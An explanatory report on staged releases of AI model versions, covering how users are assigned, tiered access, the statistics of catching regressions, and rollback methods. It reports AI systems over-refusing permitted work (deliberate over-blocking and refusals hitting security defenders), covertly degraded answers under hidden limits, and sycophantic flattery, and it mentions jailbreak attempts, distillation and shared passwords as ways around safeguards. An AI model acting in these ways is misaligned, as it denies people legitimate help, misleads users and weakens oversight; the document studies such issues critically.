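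The operator could instead pick a version at random for each request. That also sends 5% of requests to the new version, but it exposes far more people. A user who sends 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from the new version (1 − 0.95²⁰). Keeping each user on one version limits exposure to 5% of users, and when a user complains, engineers know which version to examine. But the same few people then get all the bad answers, as happened with Anthropic's "sticky" routing.

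Choosing a version at random for each message causes particular problems within a conversation. If the new version handles 5% of messages, about 40% of ten-message conversations will contain answers from both versions. Each version's input includes the other's earlier answers. The ibuprofen user might get advice from the old version to wait for a blood test, then an answer from the new one that no test is necessary. The new version might instead repeat the old version's mistake because it is in the input. Neither version would have produced that conversation alone, so engineers couldn't fairly attribute its faults to either. If the weights differ, the servers must also reprocess the whole conversation, because one model can't use another's cached computations.

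If the operator raises the new version's share of users from 5% to 25% at noon, everyone in buckets 5 to 24 changes version, including people in the middle of a conversation. To prevent this, the software has to record the version when a conversation begins and use that version until the conversation ends. Some people return to the same conversation for months, so the operator also has to decide how long to keep an old version running.

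### Requests, users, organisations and regions

The unit that the operator assigns need not be a person. The table compares the four common choices.

| Unit | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Checking server load and speed, where nobody sees a difference in the answers | Exposes most regular users and mixes versions within conversations |
| User | Chatbots and most consumer products | Colleagues and family members may get different answers to the same question |
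| Organisation | Programming assistants and other tools that teams share | Organisations differ greatly in size, so 5% of them may hold 1% or 20% of the people |
| Region | Changes that depend on language, law or local servers | Regions differ in many other ways, so the version may not explain a difference in results |

Assigning versions to whole organisations can work better than assigning them to individual users. If half of a programming team has a new version that formats code differently, the two versions will keep undoing each other's formatting in shared files, so the new version will also affect programmers who still have the old one. Assigning the entire company to one version avoids this, but one large bank could then make up most of the test group.

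Operators often combine units. They assign users at random within one region, and later open the next region.

### How Airbnb replaced its support assistant

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Airbnb, describes such a release in unusual detail. The company's support assistant handles millions of conversations a month. In the old design, a single large model decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new one, a large model chooses the action, such as showing a cancellation form or passing the case to a human, and a smaller model writes the reply. The engineers also made the change in two stages. They first tried the new division of labour with information that the old software had already collected, and only later let the large model choose what to look up.

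In the shadow run on about 1,000 messages, references to invented actions fell from 2.14% to zero. But the score for style and tone also fell, from 76.2 to 68.5, and more answers were repetitive. Airbnb had set minimum launch standards for measures such as correctness and speed, but not for tone, so the lower score did not stop the release.

Before Airbnb widened the release, 28 reviewers judged 1,173 conversations. One development version passed the checks on correctness and on whether answers matched their sources, but it failed an internal risk check, and Airbnb did not take it further. Companies rarely publish cases in which a failed check stopped a version.

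Airbnb next ran a small canary release that could fall back on the old system immediately. At the 5% stage, it assigned users at random and compared 1,346 people on the new system with 1,328 on the old one. Offers to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%, but the share of cases that reached a human hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The new assistant was therefore probably leaving out needless offers rather than keeping people from help they needed.

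Users on the new system also seemed to solve more problems by themselves. The estimated gain was 5.1 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. In later data from about 139,000 sessions in each group, the gain was roughly 1.8 points. The small stage was big enough to reveal a large change in the assistant's behaviour but not a modest benefit to users. Airbnb then expanded the new system by region and language, and kept the old one available throughout the migration. All these figures come from Airbnb, which has not released the underlying conversations.

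### Choosing people instead of percentages

Random assignment can't safely limit a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because 1% of a large public may include an attacker. OpenAI faced an early version of this problem in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. The company worried that people would use it for fake news and spam, so in February it held back the full model and published a smaller version with about 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November, after OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

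In 2019, OpenAI released increasingly capable versions of GPT-2 in stages. Anyone could download each version as it appeared, so OpenAI could not limit who used it or take it back. Its head start was also limited, because two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the largest model in August, before OpenAI had released the original. Today's largest commercial models mostly run on the operator's own servers, so the operator can give different people different capabilities from the same weights and change those capabilities later.

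On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing. The two served configurations differ in their safety classifiers and routing. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic wrote at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

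Individual users may be far from that average. A novelist might never see the notice, but a biologist would see it constantly, because Anthropic had initially arranged for most biology and chemistry questions to go to Opus. It planned a separate tier for selected biology researchers, who would get Fable without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones, so a user's permissions would depend on their field.

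According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who build their own products on Fable, unlike people who use Anthropic's apps, receive a refusal with a stated reason unless they have chosen to let another model answer. They can therefore avoid sending customers an answer from a model they did not pick, but they have to handle the refusals.

The weakness of this pairing is that Fable and Mythos use the same weights, so Fable also has the stronger abilities, behind a filter that users might get past with clever wording. People who had only the small GPT-2 could not get the large model's abilities this way, because the small model lacked them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that would defeat Fable's filter across a range of tasks, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short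 trial.

Anthropic intentionally blocks more requests than it needs to, an approach that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The classifiers also stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. The company acknowledged that this would frustrate legitimate users. It widened the margin again for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch, but more than users of its Opus 5 model would see.

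OpenAI combined tiers with a staggered schedule when it released GPT-6 Astra that month. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company placed the model at the "Critical" level of its risk scale for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

Only a small group of "alpha testers" got all of these functions. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the organisations. Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for people who defend computer systems, could use Astra for common defensive work. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers had to wait until "the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI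 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The wait annoyed some of them, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologised.

Such limits can also hurt defenders. OpenAI conceded that restricting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A request to find a program's flaw looks much the same from its owner as from a thief, so a classifier that uses only the request's text will block both. Many defenders had already faced high refusal rates from several companies' models. In August, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting lets the operator consider who is asking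 as well as what they ask, but it favours large organisations, which can prove what they do more easily than independent researchers can.

### Where the limits leak

Both methods sort accounts, which don't always correspond to individual people. A couple who share a subscription count as one user. Someone with separate accounts for work, home and a side business counts as three, and has about a 14% chance that at least one of them falls into a 5% cohort (1 − 0.95³). A visitor who isn't logged in may be assigned to a new group each time they clear their browser's cookies. This mismatch mostly makes the results of a random release less clear, but it can defeat the purpose of an access tier, because an approved security analyst can lend out a password or paste the model's answer into an email. Distillation also gets around the tier, on a large scale, by using the model's answers to transfer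 its abilities to another model.

With AI agents, a limited release can affect more people outside the chosen group. If 1% of a million users get a new agent, and each of those 10,000 agents emails 20 people who aren't customers, the release can reach up to 200,000 people whom the operator never assigned to either version. Airbnb's assistant could have a similar effect on a small scale, since it offers guests the forms for cancellations and refunds. A guest on the new system who cancels a booking also affects the host, who may be on the old system or may never have contacted support. The percentage of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure for agents. An operator could also restrict what the agent may do in the early stages, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them.

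Even a random cohort represents only the people who were eligible for it. Airbnb's platform supports 11 languages, but during the experiment, people who wrote in German, Italian, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai or Chinese went to an older bot, so the test could not show how well the new assistant would work for them. French speakers were eligible, but in one week of the test Airbnb had only 333 French messages to evaluate, compared with more than 15,000 in English. The fall in offers of human help was clear in French as well, but with so few messages, engineers could easily have missed a rare and serious error. Expanding by language, as Airbnb did, is therefore sensible, provided that engineers treat each new language as a new test.

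Another problem with tiers is that the operator may be unable to check who meets the condition. OpenAI trained Astra to follow stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content for users "known or predicted" to be under 18. Such predictions will mistake some minors for adults and some adults for minors. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the prediction is right for 95% of minors and 95% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would correctly identify 95 minors and miss 5, but it would also put 45 adults under the stricter rules. About a third of the restricted group would then be adults.

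An operator that can't reliably identify which users to restrict has to choose between restricting some users by mistake and missing some it should restrict. When the restriction is meant for teenagers, it may accept annoying some adults by treating them as teenagers. In June 2026, a US export order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

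### Testing people who don't know it

A common objection to limited releases is that they turn customers into test subjects without asking them. OpenAI's A/B test gave the flattering version of GPT-4o to a small group of users, and the company later judged the fault serious enough to roll that version back. Operators can reply that the alternative is to expose everyone at once, and that people who know they have a new version may rate it differently because it is new. Both replies are partly persuasive, but neither justifies preventing users from finding out which version they have.

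Fable 5's launch started a public argument over some customers getting a different product without being able to tell. The same complaint applies to tests, but here the difference came from a deliberate limit. Besides its visible restrictions, Fable had a limit on helping to develop leading language models, such as by designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's original statement that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction (with steering vectors), or adjust a small set of its weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

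Anthropic justified the restriction on safety grounds. It feared that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good protection, although it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its reason for keeping the restriction secret was practical. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by trying different wordings until one gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, so Anthropic could launch sooner and interfere with very few innocent requests.

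The point about probing is correct, but it leaves out much of the harm of hiding the limit. Someone who doesn't know that Fable is holding back can't report a false alarm, so Anthropic would have lost complaints that might have helped it correct its 0.03% estimate. A scientist comparing several models would have recorded a deliberate limit as a lack of ability. And anyone who worked on AI had reason to suspect every mediocre answer, including the great majority that Anthropic had not limited.

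Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the limits "secret sabotage" and thought they strengthened the suspicion that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

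Within two days Anthropic announced that these requests would also be visibly switched to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why," the company wrote, calling its first choice "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that the classifiers might flag more requests by mistake while it refined them. Users wrongly switched to the weaker model would know it had happened and could complain or go elsewhere.

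Some critics were still dissatisfied after the change because they objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others from doing the same, which would increase its lead.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy does not apply to an ordinary canary release. An attacker gains little from learning that a random draw put them in the 5% group, because there is no filter to probe. People might still judge a version differently if they know it is new, but an operator could largely avoid this by showing a neutral label, such as "version K", in every conversation, without saying which version is newer. A user who got strange advice about ibuprofen could then report which version gave it.

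## Can a limited release show that a new version is worse?

A limited release can reveal a fault that is common, appears quickly and affects something the operator measures. Engineers compare users on the new version with a control group who keep the old one. This comparison is much worse at detecting harms that are rare or slow to appear, and bad behaviour that users enjoy.

### A fair comparison

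Comparing this week's results with last week's is risky because other things change. Ratings of Microsoft's Azure Copilot, for example, fell whenever any part of Azure had an outage. If a randomly chosen control group keeps the old version, an outage lowers both groups' ratings about equally, so the difference between them still reflects the new version.

Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method developed at the ride-hailing company Uber. In their example, the new version goes to 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users on successive days, and a control group of the same size keeps the old version. The remaining users also keep the old version, but engineers leave them out of the analysis. On the fifth day everyone gets the new version, so the comparison ends.

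Equal group sizes matter because traffic changes from day to day. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, and both versions fail on 1% of them on Monday and on 3% on Saturday, when people ask harder questions. The new version handles 1% of Monday's requests and 50% of Saturday's. If the control group is everybody else, the two-day failure rate is 2.96% for the new version and 1.67% for the old, although they did equally well on each day. Statisticians call this kind of false difference Simpson's paradox. If the control group instead gets 1% of requests on Monday and 50% on Saturday, both rates are 2.96%.

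Engineers should also choose their measures before they see any results. If they track 20 unrelated measures with a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each measure requires almost twice as much data to detect the same fault. Engineers often compromise by using a few measures to decide whether to stop the release and the rest to look for explanations.

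### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Server errors | Crashes, time-outs and broken tools | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Delay | Overloaded servers or longer reasoning | Quality, since a version can be faster because it reasons less |
| Refusals | Safety classifiers that have become too strict | Whether each refusal was right; a fall may mean more help with dangerous requests |
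| Answer length | Padding, or answers cut short | Whether the missing words mattered |
| User ratings and return visits | Answers that annoy people | Mistakes that users don't notice, and flattery that they like |
| Automated grading of samples | Poor answers among thousands of conversations | Errors that the grader also makes, and faults that nobody told it to look for |

OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. All three depend heavily on what users like. The server measures in the table would not have helped, because flattery doesn't slow a server down.

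Automated grading is the only measure in the table that examines the content of many answers without relying on users. The operator takes a sample of live conversations, removes any sign of which version answered, and asks a language model to grade each answer against written criteria. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, estimates that this costs $10 to $50 per 1,000 answers, compared with at least $1,000 for human reviewers. The grades correlate with human judgements at about 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These are rough ranges from earlier studies, and they vary by task.

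A grader's mistakes make a real fault harder to detect. Suppose the true failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, and the grader catches 80% of failures but marks 2% of good answers as failures. The measured rate then rises from 2.78% to 3.17%, a difference of 0.39 percentage points instead of 0.5, and most of the reported failures are false. Detecting this rise takes about 30,000 answers in each group, nearly four times as many as with a perfect grader. Even so, grading all 60,000 would cost $600 to $3,000 at Commey's prices.

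### How much data a comparison needs

The calculation for a perfect grader starts with two choices. Engineers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and want an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a difference of a given size. For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

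The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025, or about 7,700 answers per group. With only 1,000 answers per group, the chance of detecting the rise would be about 17%. A result of "no significant difference" in a small test is therefore weak evidence that a version is safe, because the test would probably miss a failure rate that had gone up by half.

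The formula squares the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the data needed. This is why Airbnb's small test could reveal a large change but not a modest one.

Comparing both versions on the same requests, as in a shadow run, takes less data than splitting requests between them. Only requests on which one version fails and the other succeeds help to show which is better. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case. Suppose both versions fail on the same 0.5% of requests, the old version alone fails on another 0.5%, and the new version alone fails on another 1%. With the same false-alarm rate and power as before, the comparison needs about 4,700 requests, instead of 7,700 in each of two groups.

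Detecting rare harms takes far more data. If a version causes serious harm once in 100,000 interactions, the chance of seeing no case in *n* interactions is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 interactions. By then the version will have harmed about three people on average. Seeing one case also doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. Detecting a rise from one case to two per 100,000 would take about 2.4 million interactions with each version.

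These numbers hold only if someone recognises every case. If graders read only 1% of conversations, even perfect graders would need 30 million interactions for a 95% chance of seeing the harm once. A service the size of ChatGPT can reach that total quickly, but a hospital running its own assistant may never reach it.

### When the same people keep coming back

The 7,700 observations must also be independent, and repeated requests from one user are not. If someone always asks about tax law and the new version is bad at tax law, their twentieth failure adds little information beyond the first. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of requests per user and *r* is the correlation between results for the same user. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 7,700 requests provide about as much information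 as 2,700 independent ones. The operator therefore needs about 22,300 requests, from about 1,100 users, in each group.

Zhao and colleagues at Uber found the same problem in real data. They split users at random into two groups, ran the statistical test on a week of results in which neither group had a new version, and counted the false alarms. When the test treated visits by the same user as independent, the false alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit. Three corrections each brought the rate below 5%.

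They preferred a correction called the jackknife because it needs only totals, not a record of every event. The software sorts users into, say, ten sets and recalculates the average ten times, leaving out a different set each time. If a few heavy users dominate the results, leaving out their set changes the average a lot, which increases the test's estimate of uncertainty.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

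An operator worried about a new version won't wait two weeks to check the results, but a standard test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single check. If engineers check daily and each day adds the same amount of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five days and 25% after 20. It keeps rising for as long as they keep checking, because random variation eventually produces a misleading result.

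A *sequential test* lets engineers check the results repeatedly. At each check, the software calculates how many times more likely the data are if the versions differ than if they don't. The test that Uber used averages this ratio over many possible sizes of difference. If the versions are equally good, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often engineers check.

The Uber test has a wider margin of error than a test that checks the results only once. At the 5% level, a single check requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of random variation in the result), while the Uber test requires at least about three. By the team's approximation, an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 1.5% would take roughly 12,500 observations per group instead of 7,700. But the sequential test can stop early if the new version is much worse,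 whereas a fixed test would keep exposing people to that version until its planned end.

Zhao and colleagues combined the test with three rules for widening a release. The simplest follows a timetable unless there is an alert. The second makes the next group just big enough to detect the smallest change that engineers care about. The third limits the risk by using the largest group for which the chance of losing more than, say, 1,000 orders stays below 10%.

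Suppose, for example, that the estimated difference between the versions is zero so far, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The risk rule then allows 1,000 / (1.28 × 0.005), or about 156,000 users in total, on the new version. If further data halve that standard deviation, the rule allows twice as many.

The team tried the rules on a week of Uber data, adding an artificial change of about 5% to one group. In 200 trials of each rule, the software detected the change 97% to 99% of the time, and it raised a false alarm in at most 1.5% of trials without a change. The risk rule detected the change after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 hours for a timetable of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. In both cases, 12% of trials exceeded the permitted loss. With a faster timetable, which jumped from 1% to 10%, 22% of trials exceeded it.

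This test was fairly easy. The measure averaged 70%, so a 5% change was about 3.5 percentage points, seven times the rise from 1% to 1.5%. The paper warns that a version may have faults even if it triggers no alert, and it recommends that teams start with a simple timetable.

### When to promote, hold or roll back

A rule for acting on the results needs at least three outcomes, because the data are often unclear. Suppose an operator will tolerate a rise in failures of up to 0.3 percentage points. It could promote the new version if the whole margin of error around the measured rise is below 0.3, roll it back if the whole margin is above 0.3, and otherwise keep it at its present share. For a severe harm, one confirmed case might be enough for a rollback.

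Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule for models that sort records into categories and become less accurate as the world changes. When their software detects such a change, it retrains the model if it has received enough correct answers to learn from and accuracy has fallen far enough. Otherwise, it keeps the old model and alerts a person.

A retrained model handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known answers, then all cases until another 600 have known answers. The software rolls the model back if it is more than three percentage points less accurate than the old one, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if always guessing the most common category would do better.

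To be promoted, the new model must also beat the old one on the cases where only one of them is right. The software subtracts the old model's wins from the new model's and divides by the square root of the number of such cases. The result must be at least 1. If there are 60 such cases and the new model wins 34 to 26, the result is 8/√60 = 1.03, and the new model stays. At 33 to 27, the result is 0.77, and the old model returns. This threshold is low enough that about 16% of new models no better than the old one would pass by luck.

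The researchers compared the full rule with six alternatives on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial faults added. The data included electricity prices, weather and flights. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When retraining lowered the score by only as much as one wrong prediction, the best score on every stream came from one of two simpler policies, although one stream was a tie. One policy retrained on a fixed schedule and the other whenever the data seemed to change, and both gave the new model to everyone at once.

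In a follow-up, the researchers removed the canary stages from the full rule, which also made rollback impossible. The score rose on 11 of the 13 streams and fell on one. The canary had rejected many new models that would have helped, while the old models grew more out of date. The canary also didn't help much when the researchers corrupted some of the data in a way that was hard to detect. The full rule then rolled back in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored worse than immediate release in all 30, partly because it trained new models on fewer examples.

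This is useful evidence that caution has a downside, but it doesn't show that chatbot operators should stop using canary releases. The releases were simulated, no language models were involved, and the right answers always arrived eventually. Every wrong prediction counted the same, so a policy got no extra credit for avoiding especially harmful ones. When retraining was more expensive, the full rule beat both simple policies and doing nothing on four streams.

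Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, measured safety separately from task completion and got a more favourable result. They simulated six rounds of upgrades to a robot's skills. With immediate upgrades, the robot completed 72.9% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With checks, shadow runs and gradual activation, it completed 67.4%, and no activations were unsafe. A staged release looks better when some mistakes matter more than others, as when people ask a chatbot about medicines.

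The thresholds are hard to copy from one system to another. In Sadeghian and colleagues' experiments, sending 10% of cases to the new model instead of 20% raised the score by 12,384 on one stream and lowered it by 2,945 on another. An operator would need to tune its own thresholds, preferably on records of past releases with known outcomes.

### One prompt can help and hurt

A new version can be clearly better overall and still be seriously worse in some respects. Commey tested two small language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on three kinds of task with 30 cases each: extracting facts in a strict computer-readable format, answering questions with citations to given sources, and following exact instructions. Commey compared a basic prompt with four longer ones that added general advice or rules.

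With one set of added rules, Qwen's passes rose from 4 to 22 on the 30 extraction cases, but fell from 26 to 9 on the citation cases and from 20 to 17 on the instruction cases. The total only went from 50 passes out of 90 to 48, so an engineer looking only at the total would have seen little sign of these changes.

The most extensive prompt raised Qwen's total to 65 because extraction improved to a perfect 30, but citation fell from 26 to 16. A canary release judged on the total would have promoted this prompt, even though it was worse for people who relied on cited sources. The mix of live traffic can make this problem worse. If 90% of requests were extraction and 10% needed citations, the first set of rules would raise Qwen's overall pass rate from about 21% to 69%.

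Commey ran each case only once, so some of the smaller changes, such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16 on citation, may be due to chance. Qwen's larger fall, to 9, is unlikely to be. The gains in extraction overstate the improvement, because the basic prompt often failed only because the model added text around a usable answer. The citation checks tested for source markers and expected words, which couldn't establish that an answer was true. Still, the experiment shows why an operator should set a separate threshold for each important task.

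### What more data cannot fix

The same applies to groups of people. Suppose a new version raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% for a group that makes up 1% of users, such as speakers of a less common language. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.04%, and detecting that would require nearly a million users on each version. If engineers look at this group separately, they need only about 280 of its members on each version, which they could find among 28,000 users per version.

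But operators have to know which group to look at. An operator can easily tell what language someone is using, but it usually doesn't know who has an eating disorder or is becoming psychotic, and it may have good privacy reasons not to find out. Checking hundreds of possible groups also brings back the problem of false alarms. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that decisions based only on overall figures can entrench unequal effects on subgroups.

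A limited release can also be too short to reveal a harm. A two-week test will miss one that appears only after a month of daily use, however many users it has. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could develop this slowly. Saved memories could also change a version's behaviour after the test. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

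Even when effects appear sooner, the test period may differ from what follows. On the electricity data, Sadeghian and colleagues tried a way of assigning cases that made accuracy estimates 2.3 times more precise. The added precision didn't lead to better decisions, because a few hundred cases from one period could still differ from the next 10,000.

When users like behaviour that harms them, more data on their preferences can mislead developers. A larger A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked it, and so made the company more confident in its mistaken decision to release it.

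A limited release can also understate the harm from changes that interact. Suppose two changes are each on trial with a random 5% of users. Each is harmless alone, but together they spoil 20% of answers. Only 5% of the users in either trial have both changes, so each trial shows failures rising by one percentage point. When both changes go to everyone, failures rise by 20 points. Testing the combination before the full launch would reveal this, but only if the operator measures the right thing. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy when it tested GPT-4o's combined changes.

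### Experts, live tests and a permanent control group

Expert judgement can catch faults that nobody has measured. Some of OpenAI's testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, and the company later promised to let such worries block a launch. But experts also raise concerns about harmless changes. If every vague worry stopped a launch, managers would soon find ways around the rule.

When an expert is worried about a new version, it is better to hold the release and test for the problem. OpenAI's staff could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often each version praised it. If one version failed 10% of the time and the other 20%, about 200 conversations per version would have been enough to show the difference. The test would have delayed the launch by days, which seems worthwhile given that OpenAI had to withdraw the update within a week.

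Live tests work best for faults in the systems that run the model. The operator sends questions with known answers to the same servers that customers use, as Anthropic promised to do after its routing error. At that error's initial rate of 0.8%, about 370 test questions, each in a new conversation, would have given a 95% chance that at least one reached a wrong server. If a wrong server spoiled only one answer in ten, engineers would have needed about 3,700 questions for the same chance of getting a spoiled answer, and they would still have had to distinguish it from the model's ordinary mistakes.

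Engineers can also design these tests for unusual conditions, such as a programming session that has been idle for over an hour, without reading anyone's private conversations. But they have to think of the condition first, so live tests are more useful for keeping a known fault from returning than for discovering a new one.

A permanent control group is the most direct way to look for slow harms. The operator keeps a small random group on an old version for months while everyone else gets the updates. OpenAI did not include one in its list of remedies after the GPT-4o episode, but a company of its size would have enough users. Suppose it kept 5 million people on an old version and compared them with 5 million on the current one, and that a serious crisis normally affected one user in 100,000 each month. If the current version raised that rate by half, there would be about 150 cases in the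 control group after three months and 225 in the other, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

The control group would have to go without improvements, though, and the operator would have to keep maintaining the old version. If the operator gave both groups urgent safety fixes, as it probably should, the comparison would gradually become less clean. The comparison would also measure the combined effect of several months of updates, so engineers would still have to work out which update caused any difference.

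The old version may not be a good baseline either. In April 2025, a control group would have been using the March version of GPT-4o, which Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. The company would also need to know which users had a crisis. People who go to hospital don't usually tell a chatbot's operator, so the company would have to ask users or look for signs of a crisis in their conversations.

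## How is a bad change reversed, and what decides the speed?

An operator usually has several ways to reverse a change, and the quickest ones often leave part of the fault in place. OpenAI could edit GPT-4o's system prompt in one night, but it took about 24 hours to move everyone back to an older version. The table ranks the main methods from fastest to slowest. The times are rough and start once engineers have decided what to reverse.

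| Method | Time to take effect | What it restores | What it leaves in place | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a feature flag | Seconds to minutes | The old function | Data that the new function has written | The flag, and an old function that still works |
| Editing the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The old instructions, or a correction | The weights, and bad answers earlier in a conversation | Saved prompts and a quick set of tests |
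| Tightening a safety classifier | Minutes to hours | Nothing, but it blocks some bad answers | The fault itself | A classifier that can recognise the fault |
| Routing to an old version that is still loaded | Minutes, with enough machines | The old model's behaviour | Memories and search indexes that the new version changed | Running copies of the old version |
| Reloading old weights | Minutes per machine, hours for a large service | The old model's behaviour | The same memories and indexes | Stored weights and the software that fits them |
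| Updating an app on users' devices | Days to weeks | The old app's behaviour | The fault, for everyone who does not update | A way to send updates |

A flag works only if engineers built it in before the trouble started. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) points out that adding one during an outage requires the kind of release that engineers are trying to avoid. The old function must also still work, and it may not if, for example, someone has since deleted a database column that it reads.

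A prompt edit takes effect at the next request. However, the system prompt comes before the rest of the conversation, so changing it usually makes the servers' cached copy of each conversation useless. With 100,000 active conversations of 10,000 tokens each, the servers would have to process a billion tokens again.

Tightening a classifier can block many good answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the stricter setting blocks 90% of dangerous answers and 1% of good ones. Out of a million answers, it blocks 900 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 good ones, and lets 100 dangerous ones through. Blocking that many good answers may be acceptable for a day if the danger is serious.

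Changes to mobile apps are the slowest to reverse because the operator has to wait for users to install the fix. If 30% of those still on the faulty version update each day, about 8% will still be on it after a week (0.7⁷). paddo therefore advises shipping risky mobile app changes behind a flag that is off at release and that the operator can control from its own servers.

### Reloading a model

Getting old weights running on one machine can take less than a second or more than three minutes, depending mainly on where the weights are. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) started six models of 1 to 14 billion weights on a server that had never run them, and each took between 57 and 85 seconds. For a model with 7 billion weights, loading the weights took only 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds. Compiling the model for the chip took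 24.4 seconds, and setting up the software and measuring the chip's memory took most of the rest.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives nearly the opposite result for a model with 8 billion weights. The model started in about 11 seconds when its weights were already in the machine's memory, but took 138.5 seconds when they were loaded from local storage and 201.2 seconds over a network. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in storage and from the compiling that Kim and colleagues' server had to do from scratch.

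An operator preparing for a rollback should therefore keep the old version's compiled files as well as its weights. For the 7-billion-weight model, those files took up 34 megabytes and saved 27 seconds. But the serving software looks them up with a key that depends on the other programs installed, so upgrading one of those programs after the last release can make the server compile everything again.

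Larger models take longer to load. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary software took 45 to 117 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, although the hardware could have moved the data in about 1.2 seconds. The software was slow because it moved tens of thousands of small pieces separately. When the weights were stored as one block, they could be copied from a machine that already had the model to several others in about 0.3 seconds. This would speed up a rollback only if at least one nearby machine still had the old version.

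The operator can also keep the old weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on its AI chips. In *C2CServe* (2026), switching to a model stored this way took 50 milliseconds, or 318 milliseconds for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. That system depends on an unusually fast link between the two kinds of memory. *Talaria* (2026) describes how a server switching between very large models must save or rebuild each model's caches and memory pools as well as change the weights.

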